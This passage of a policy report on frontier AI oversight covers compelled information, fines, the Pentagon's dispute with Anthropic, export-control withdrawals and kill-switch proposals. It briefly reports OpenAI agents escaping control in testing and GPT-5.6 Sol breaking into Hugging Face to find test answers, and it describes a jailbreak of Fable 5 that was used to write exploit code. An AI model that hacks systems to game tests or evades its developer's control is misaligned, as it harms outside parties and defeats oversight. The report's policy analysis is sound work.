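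Training computation is also hard to measure. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 3 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning. The total, 9 × 10^25, is below the threshold. But if the developer also used 2 × 10^25 operations to generate artificial training data, and the law counts those, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold, and regulators would have to spend time checking their calculations.

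The case for company-based duties is especially strong for compelled information, because many of the facts officials need are about the company, such as who can access its model weights, whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems, and how it decides which models its staff may use. A duty tied to the company would cover these from the start, and the developer could not avoid a question by arguing that a model was too small or had not yet reached the market.

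A spending threshold could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying one whose weights are public. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that model-based rules have some role, and requiring all developers above a modest size to report incidents would deal with part of the problem. Spending can also be hard to measure, because a large technology company could record the cost of its AI chips under its cloud business. But companies already produce audited accounts, while nobody routinely audits how many operations were used to train a model.

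The American laws mix the two approaches and lose some of the benefit. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use a company's size to decide who has the fuller duties, but these duties mostly concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer could therefore use a very capable model below that threshold internally and leave it out of its summaries. It would be better to require any company large enough to be covered to report on every model it has reason to think dangerous, regardless of how much computation was used in training.

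### Information scores

| Compelled information, on paper / in use | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| US federal government | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| EU | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| American states | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

These scores count a general power, such as a subpoena or a data-protection notice, only if officials have directed it at frontier AI risks. Otherwise almost every government would score 3 for powers it has never used for this purpose. The rule matters most for the US. The Defense Production Act counts in 2024, when Biden's order applied it to developers, but not after Trump revoked the order. A reader who thinks an available power should count even when no order uses it could keep the federal on-paper score at 3.

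The US in-use score for 2024 is 2 because developers had to answer a standard survey, but there is no public sign that officials followed up with questions about particular incidents. In 2026 the administration's pressure on developers may have made its questions as hard to refuse as its requests for tests, but the in-use score stays at 1 because there is no public record of what officials learned from those questions.

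The EU's fixed duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The missing summaries of training data show how weak the duties were during that year. The EU's in-use score rises to 3 in 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic replied to formal questions about specific incidents after their voluntary documents were inadequate. The score does not reach 4 because the Commission cannot clearly see how developers use unreleased models.

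The states score 0 at the end of 2025 because SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Their in-use score for 2026 is 2 because developers have published the safety frameworks the law requires. The incident reports and internal-risk summaries are confidential, so a reader who wants proof that California has received them might prefer a 1. The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027 and should provide some of that proof.

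## What penalties does the law set for refusing?

Of the four governments, only the EU has an AI law that punishes refusal itself. The European Commission must state the possible fines whenever it formally asks a developer for information or access. California and New York fine developers for breaking other duties, such as the duty to report incidents. Britain and the US federal government have no statutory penalty for refusing a safety test.

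| Law or arrangement | Maximum penalty | Does it punish refusal itself? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for refusing information, access or a requested measure |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Not expressly |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Only a failure to file required documents and reports |
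| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only a failure to file required documents and reports |
| British tests by AISI | None | No |
| US federal tests | None | No |

### The EU's fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single cap on fines of 3% of turnover or €15 million. It explicitly covers a developer that ignores a request for information, answers misleadingly or fails to give testers access. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million, which the legal text does not support. That figure probably comes from the Act's general penalties. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a vendor's guide, lists a 1% tier there for misleading information, separately from the fines for developers of general-purpose models.

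The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but not that its model is dangerous. Blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", said Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, according to Stan. This matters because officials can hardly prove that a model is unsafe if they have been denied access to it.

The €15 million figure applies to developers with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less. A well-funded company with annual turnover of only €30 million could be fined half that amount.

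Before fining a developer, the Commission has to follow a procedure:

1. It opens proceedings.
2. It sends the developer its preliminary findings and, on request, gives it access to the file.
3. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
4. The Commission sets the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also consider any commitments the developer has made, including under a code of practice.
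5. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for access, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. A developer therefore can't avoid a fine by stalling for a few months, but the fine may come long after the developer has replaced the model.

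### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets officials ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are binding in practice because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores them.

No court has decided whether the Commission could withdraw a model simply because its developer refused a test. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal doesn't require an evaluation and need only be "necessary and appropriate". Officials could argue that withdrawal is necessary when a company won't let them check a model that may be dangerous. The company could reply that it makes no sense to require an evaluation for the milder measure but not for the harsher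 one.

The Commission can block a model before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find prima facie (on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act. A refusal to give access might count as the breach, but officials would still need evidence of the urgent risk.

Article 93 also lets the Commission settle with developers of the most advanced models. If a developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This could improve safety sooner than a long dispute over a fine.

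### State fines

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four grounds for a fine:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework
- failing to report a serious incident
- failing to follow the company's own framework

Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. Refusing a test is not on the list of violations, because California has no right to demand one. But if a developer's framework promised that government testers would see every new model before release, skipping a test would breach the framework, and California could fine it. The developer could avoid the fine by changing its framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

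The fines also apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have to report serious incidents too, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't. A company with a powerful model but little revenue could therefore hide an incident without risking a fine under this law.

New York's attorney general will enforce similar duties. The Department of Financial Services can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its ownership and addresses or to correct false information, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A full year of these charges would come to $365,000.

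Legislators in California and New York cut their maximum fines by 90%. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists New York's original maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Small fines make some sense in a law that is mainly about transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy by letting companies design their own safety practices and having the state check their claims. But the state can't learn much from a company that would rather pay $1 million than report an incident.

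### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out.

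The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Relying on the older laws makes sense because SB 53 generally requires a developer to report a loss of control only if someone is hurt, and its penalty clause provides only for fines. Bonta also wants a court order to make OpenAI stop its risky testing.

The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000. If it decided that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

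The lawsuit is about OpenAI's conduct, not a refusal to cooperate. But Bonta also served the company with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). This is a good argument for raising the states' December 2026 score for compelled information from 2 to 3, because a state has now used a general power to question a frontier developer about a safety failure.

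### British and federal tests

Britain and the US federal government can't fine a developer for refusing a safety test because neither requires testing by law. Anthropic broke no British testing law when it released Mythos 5.1 without a test by AISI, and Meta broke no federal law by staying outside CAISI's agreements. President Trump's June order describes its testing scheme as voluntary and sets no fine. Barmann noted that Congress has not passed the comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support.

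A testing agreement could include its own penalty, and the full terms are not public. But a developer could avoid such a penalty by not signing.

In 2024, when Biden's order was in force, anyone who wilfully refused to answer the US government's survey could be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year under the Defense Production Act. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would probably take the threat of prison seriously.

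The federal government also has export controls and blacklisting, but Congress did not write either as a penalty for refusing an AI test.

### When does refusing pay?

Consider a developer with worldwide turnover of $50 billion a year, or about $95,000 a minute.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of turnover | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
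| California, or New York's first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |

The EU's cap is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it is a smaller share of current turnover for a fast-growing company. If this developer's turnover had been $25 billion the year before, its maximum fine would be $750 million, or 1.5% of its current turnover.

The size of a fine matters less if the developer doesn't expect to pay it. We can write the expected cost of refusing as

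expected cost = p × F + D

where p is the chance that officials catch and fine the developer, F is the fine, and D is the expected cost of any delay that the refusal causes, such as a launch that officials hold up. A developer that cares only about money will refuse if it gains more than this.

Suppose a European test would delay the launch of a new model by four weeks, and the model would earn a profit of $10 million a day. Refusing the test would then gain the developer $280 million. If D is $50 million and p is 10%, refusing has an expected cost of 0.1 × $1.5 billion + $50 million = $200 million, so the developer refuses. If p is 20%, the expected cost rises to $350 million and the developer accepts the test. The break-even value of p is a little over 15%.

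That calculation assumes the maximum fine, which the Commission may be reluctant to impose in its first case. If the developer expected a fine of only 0.5% of turnover, or $250 million, it would refuse unless p was above 92%.

The power to block a model helps because it raises D. Suppose a fifth of the model's profit, or $2 million a day, comes from Europe, and the developer expects a 25% chance that the Commission would block the model for 180 days if it refused. That adds $90 million (0.25 × $360 million) to the expected cost of refusing. Even with p at 10%, the total is $290 million, so the developer accepts the test. A modest chance of losing sales can therefore matter as much as a large increase in the chance of a fine.

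The state fines are so small that the chance of detection makes little difference to a developer's incentive to report. If reporting an incident would delay a launch by one day and cost the developer $10 million, staying silent would still save it $9 million, even if it were certain to pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation.

The formula also leaves out harm to everyone else. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk of more than $1 billion in property damage. If hiding an incident raised the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected harm would be $10 million, ten times the maximum fine.

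These numbers are invented, and some executives would obey the law even if breaking it were profitable. But a penalty matters most for companies whose executives wouldn't, or for any company that is behind its competitors in releasing its next model.

### Publicity, lawsuits and investors

A defender of small fines could reply that a violation costs the company much more than the fine. Customers may leave, investors may worry about what else the company has hidden, and people harmed by a model may use the violation as evidence in court. If being caught would cost our developer another 1% of turnover, or $500 million, even a 10% chance of being caught would add $50 million to the expected cost, far more than the $10 million it would gain by hiding an incident.

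This reply is partly right, and SB 53 strengthens it by raising the chance that the public finds out. The law protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. A developer that hides an incident therefore depends on the silence of the employees most likely to object.

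Publicity can punish companies for honesty. A company that reports an incident may face bad headlines and a lawsuit, both of which it would avoid by successfully hiding the incident. Lawmakers can correct this by making concealment much more expensive than disclosure, but a $1 million fine adds very little to the cost of concealment.

Publicity is also an unreliable penalty for refusing a test. Governments often keep their testing arrangements secret, so customers may never learn of a refusal. Customers who do learn of one may not care, as long as the model works well and its rivals have similar problems. OpenAI's defence that every major lab faces the same challenge may persuade some of them. Bad publicity can make a fine more effective, but it is a poor reason to keep the fine small.

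### Sanctions scores

| Sanctions, on paper / in use | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| US federal government | 2 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |
| EU | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 1 |
| American states | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 |

The on-paper scores cover penalties that lawmakers wrote for frontier AI duties or that officials attached to those duties, as Biden's order did through the Defense Production Act. Public criticism needs no legal basis, so it counts only toward the in-use scores. Britain's in-use score is 1 from 2025 because lawmakers publicly accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Readers who count only ministers' actions might score it 0.

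The EU scores 4 on paper in December 2026 because the Commission can have a model withdrawn. It scores 1 in use because the Commission has publicly pressed OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks but has not publicly fined a developer or restricted a model. Both companies answered the Commission's formal questions, and a reader who thinks they did so to avoid a fine could raise the in-use score to 3. But they had already volunteered some documents, so they might have answered without the threat of a fine.

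The states score 2 on paper because of SB 53's fines. California's lawsuit has brought OpenAI bad publicity but no court-ordered penalty so far, so the states' in-use score is 1. If the court ordered OpenAI to stop testing certain models, the states could score 4 through laws much older than frontier AI.

The federal government's in-use score is blank because it depends on export controls and blacklisting, which the administration used against Anthropic in 2026.

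## How has the US government pressed developers without an AI statute?

In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic, made it withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit a launch, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Officials used older laws on government purchasing and exports against Anthropic, while OpenAI complied with a request.

| Episode | What officials wanted | Legal tool | What the company did | How long it lasted |
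|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic, from February | Military use of Claude without the company's last two limits | Procurement laws on supply chain risk | Refused, then sued | Still in court in late November |
| June 12 directive | No foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Withdrew both models for everyone | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | A launch to selected partners only | None publicly invoked | Limited the launch | 12 days |

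### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company thought Claude was too unreliable to control weapons, and argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

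Both limits were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having "veto power" over the military, and on 24 February he gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

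Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth then made formal designations under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

The Californian case concerned a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Officials had argued that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but in court they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust a company that had criticised them in the press. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the risk assessment had emailed Amodei that the two sides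 were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 27 August the court ruled the designation unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against protected speech, given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and exceeded its powers under the statute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

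The Pentagon won the other case. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

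The legal dispute is largely about whether a supplier can be a supply chain risk without meaning any harm. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

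A military that depends on a model may reasonably worry if the supplier disagrees with it about how to use the model, but that worry only justifies choosing another supplier, which the Californian court agreed the Pentagon was free to do. The full D.C. Circuit had not acted on Anthropic's request for a rehearing by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one.

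In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of defence work, which is much less than Hegseth announced. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers. But a company can lose business before the government narrows a threat. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that, within two weeks of Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

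Anthropic has still not publicly given up either limit. The Pentagon could punish the company but not get what it wanted, so the episode is better evidence of a severe sanction than of strong leverage. The episode also shows that a government can use its power over developers to remove safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a presidential directive on 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

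### The June 12 directive

A week later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from Americans too, though the directive did not cover them.

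The directive followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic disputes that officials asked it to pause the release, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. The company also said the jailbreak had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could find.

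Both sides have some support. Amazon had little reason to exaggerate a problem at a company it had invested in, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Both accounts of the alleged refusal could be sincere if officials thought they had made a request while Anthropic thought it was discussing a bug. A dated, written request would settle this, but neither side is known to have published one.

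The government's aim was also unclear, because officials gave three different reasons:

- In the letter itself, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- Sacks emphasised the jailbreak.
- An unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

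All three reasons could be true, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could screen its customers more carefully, repair the safeguard or wait. The company could not tell when it had done enough without knowing which reason mattered most.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. DW reported that in return Anthropic agreed to:

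- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic added a filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. It also agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release and to set aside computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Because he did not define which circumstances would count, the firm saw the arrangement as a continuing restraint on Anthropic.

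The government thus used a sanction to get access and information that no statute entitled it to. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity is a good reason to raise the federal in-use score for compelled information from 1 to 2, although outsiders don't know what the company has reported.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

The directive relied on export controls, which the Commerce Department administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department usually extends these controls by publishing a rule, but it can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

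The deemed-export rule treats a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. Lutnick's announcement that the controls were over mentioned "deemed export", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Three invented cases show where the law is clear and where it is not.

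| Case | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| A Canadian on a work visa opens the model's weights in Anthropic's San Francisco office | Probably yes, if the weights are controlled |
| A customer in France gets the model to write working attack code | Arguably, because the code may itself be controlled technology |
| A customer in France asks the model to edit a letter | Doubtful, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the answer contains nothing dangerous |

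The directive covered all three. To justify including the letter-writer, officials would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop other customers from obtaining attack code. The legal question therefore depends partly on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that existing law may not cover such access. The bill makes it harder to argue that existing law already does, though a government lawyer could reply that Congress sometimes confirms a power that officials already have.

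No court resolved the question, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from most ordinary judicial review, though a company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution.

The government did little internal review either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A congressional letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), called the directive a "significant new application" of export-control powers.

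A control on weights could also make a model less safe. Rozenshtein notes that it could lock out foreign researchers at Anthropic whose help the company needs to fix the flaw.

### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

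Officials are not known to have cited any law. The voluntary testing scheme in Trump's June order did not exist yet, since its deadline was 1 August. OpenAI accepted this review, though it told the government that such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

OpenAI's change of plan is unusually strong evidence of leverage. The company may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as its government contracts, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models and had good reason to take the request seriously.

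The delay did not address the danger from models that OpenAI runs itself. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test by finding the answers. Limiting customers' access could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the models. Chatham House made the broader criticism that restricting models just before release does not control or slow their development.

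### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that Trump had created the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime". It said the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. Transformer went further, writing that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model.

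The government can reply that it acted reluctantly. Sacks said it used export controls as a last resort against a serious threat, after Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Trump's June order also disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had added a filter that CAISI called "extraordinarily strong". This supports the government's case, because officials who simply wanted to harm the company would have had little reason to lift them so soon. Even the Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate.

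Other evidence is less favourable. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which suggests that at least one senior official saw the directive as part of the earlier quarrel. The GPT-5.6 request is also hard to explain as a response to a specific threat, because nobody has publicly identified a jailbreak or breach that prompted it.

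In June and July 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could offer its newest model to everyone until officials agreed, which was close to a licensing requirement. "Licensing" is still slightly too strong a word, because a licence is permission that everyone in a given position must get in advance, usually under published criteria. Fable 5 was already on sale when the government intervened, and Meta stayed outside the federal testing agreements for weeks without any visible penalty. Whether this has become a lasting system depends on the framework, which the administration has not published.

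### Do unpredictable sanctions make developers safer?

The main objection to this way of governing is that severe but unpredictable sanctions teach developers to please officials instead of making their models safer. Suppose a ban would cost a developer $500 million and it expects a 10% chance of one. It has two ways to reduce that chance:

| Option | Cost | Chance of a ban afterwards | Expected saving |
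|---|---|---|---|
| Better safeguards | $20 million | 8% | $10 million |
| Dropping its public criticism of the government | $5 million | 4% | $30 million |

A developer that cares only about money will drop the criticism and skip the safeguards. If officials instead published a safety standard and banned only models that failed it, the same safeguards might cut the chance of a ban to 2%. The safeguards would then save the developer an expected $40 million, twice their cost, while dropping the criticism would save nothing. A less severe ban under clear rules could therefore improve safety more than a harsher one that depends on officials' mood.

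The Pentagon dispute fits the objection well, because the California court found that officials had punished Anthropic mainly for its criticism. Favouritism is a related danger. The Center for American Progress warned that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. It did not report that this had happened.

Unpredictable sanctions can also discourage honesty. Anthropic had warned loudly about Mythos's hacking ability, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun responded to the directive with "one reaps what one sows", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Other developers could decide to say less about what their models can do. Companies that find a flaw in a partner's model may also hesitate to report it after Amazon's report led to a worldwide shutdown.

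The government's treatment of OpenAI makes this worse. Anthropic lost both models for more than two weeks over a jailbreak, yet the federal government is not known to have restricted any OpenAI model after the Hugging Face break-in, in which models actually attacked another company. The government may have private reasons for the difference, but developers can learn only from what they see.

However, the June 12 directive improved safety by leading Anthropic to strengthen its filter and promise earlier access to future models. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the Pentagon's blacklisting, which did not make Claude safer, and less strongly to export controls if officials say what they want fixed.

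### Does a state need an emergency brake?

A government may have to act within hours if people are using a model to build weapons or attack hospitals. Ordinary enforcement, such as the EU's procedure for fines, is too slow for that, so a letter with a 90-minute deadline would help.

Anthropic itself accepts the need for such a power. Two days before the directive, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress likewise wants Congress to consider a power to restrict models temporarily. The critics mainly object to how officials used the power rather than to the power itself.

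Cutting off access to a model can also do harm. Governments and companies abroad were using Mythos to find weaknesses in important systems, and they lost access along with everyone else. The EU lost its access only days after Anthropic had offered it. The directive also didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models. That made sense if the danger was foreign spies, but the directive would have helped little if the danger was a model escaping control inside the company.

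The Center for American Progress named two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. It recommended that any law giving the president such a power also require public disclosure, let developers challenge the decision in court and possibly let Congress overrule it. Those safeguards would not have to delay the first order. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but end the suspension after, say, 14 days unless a judge had seen the evidence and agreed to extend it.

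Any kill-switch law should also specify whether it covers models that a developer uses only internally. Otherwise, officials might be able to stop customers from using a dangerous model but not stop the developer from running it.

In August, five senators asked the administration for some of what such a law would contain, including its standards for restricting a model and a way for companies to challenge a decision. They also warned that unpredictable controls would push customers towards Chinese models.

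### Constitutional limits

The Constitution would allow some kinds of licensing and probably forbid others. The California ruling illustrates two limits. Officials cannot use a national security power to punish a company for its opinions, and they normally have to give a company notice and a chance to respond before punishing it. The court noted that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping notice and response, so a faster procedure might be lawful in a real emergency.

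The limits on licensing speech are stricter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that film censors must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow prompt access to a court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to export controls. It sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption code without a licence, partly because officials had too much discretion over licences. The court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the case settled little.

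Courts have not decided how far these protections cover an AI model. The government could argue that it was restricting a hacking tool, not an opinion. That argument would be fairly strong for a model that writes attack code, but much weaker if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers before approving it. A licensing law would be most likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only specific dangerous abilities, set deadlines for officials and let developers appeal.

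Courts may also defer to the government when it invokes national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

### The federal sanctions score

| Sanctions, on paper / in use | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
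|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |

The in-use score is 0 at the end of 2024 because there is no public sign that officials penalised or threatened a developer under Biden's reporting duty. It remains 0 at the end of 2025 because Hegseth's ultimatum came two months later. It rises to 4 in 2026 because the June 12 directive took two models off the market. The blacklisting alone would not justify a 4 because it restricted who could use Claude for government and defence work but didn't stop its general sale.

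The on-paper score stays at 0 in December 2026 because there is still no statutory penalty. A partial exception is Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he threatens new controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Counting the letter could raise the on-paper score to 4 for Anthropic, but it gives officials no stated power over any other developer.

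## Can a developer withdraw or relocate?

When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company shut them down and negotiated rather than trying to leave the country. A developer that dislikes a government's demands has three ways to exit, and some are far harder than others.

| Exit | What the developer gives up | Governments it threatens most |
|---|---|---|
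| Ending or skipping a testing agreement | Goodwill and a free expert check | UK |
| Withholding a product from a market | Sales in that market | EU |
| Moving the company | Chips, staff, investors and banking | US federal government, California |

Skipping a test has so few consequences that a developer can do it for one model and cooperate on the next, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. An American developer is just as free to end its agreement with CAISI, but it would still be subject to export controls and would have to move abroad to escape them.

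### Could a frontier developer leave the US?

The AI safety group Redwood Research published the fullest argument that it could not, in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. The essay is about a complete departure. A company that moved its head office to Toronto but kept renting servers in Virginia would still depend on suppliers that must obey American orders. To become independent, it would have to take its chips, money, staff and technology with it. The argument has four premises:

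1. The government can keep the chips in the country. Advanced AI chips are under export controls, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the company sells them to nobody. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer would have to move millions.
2. The government can freeze the money. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A relocation would almost certainly involve such transactions.
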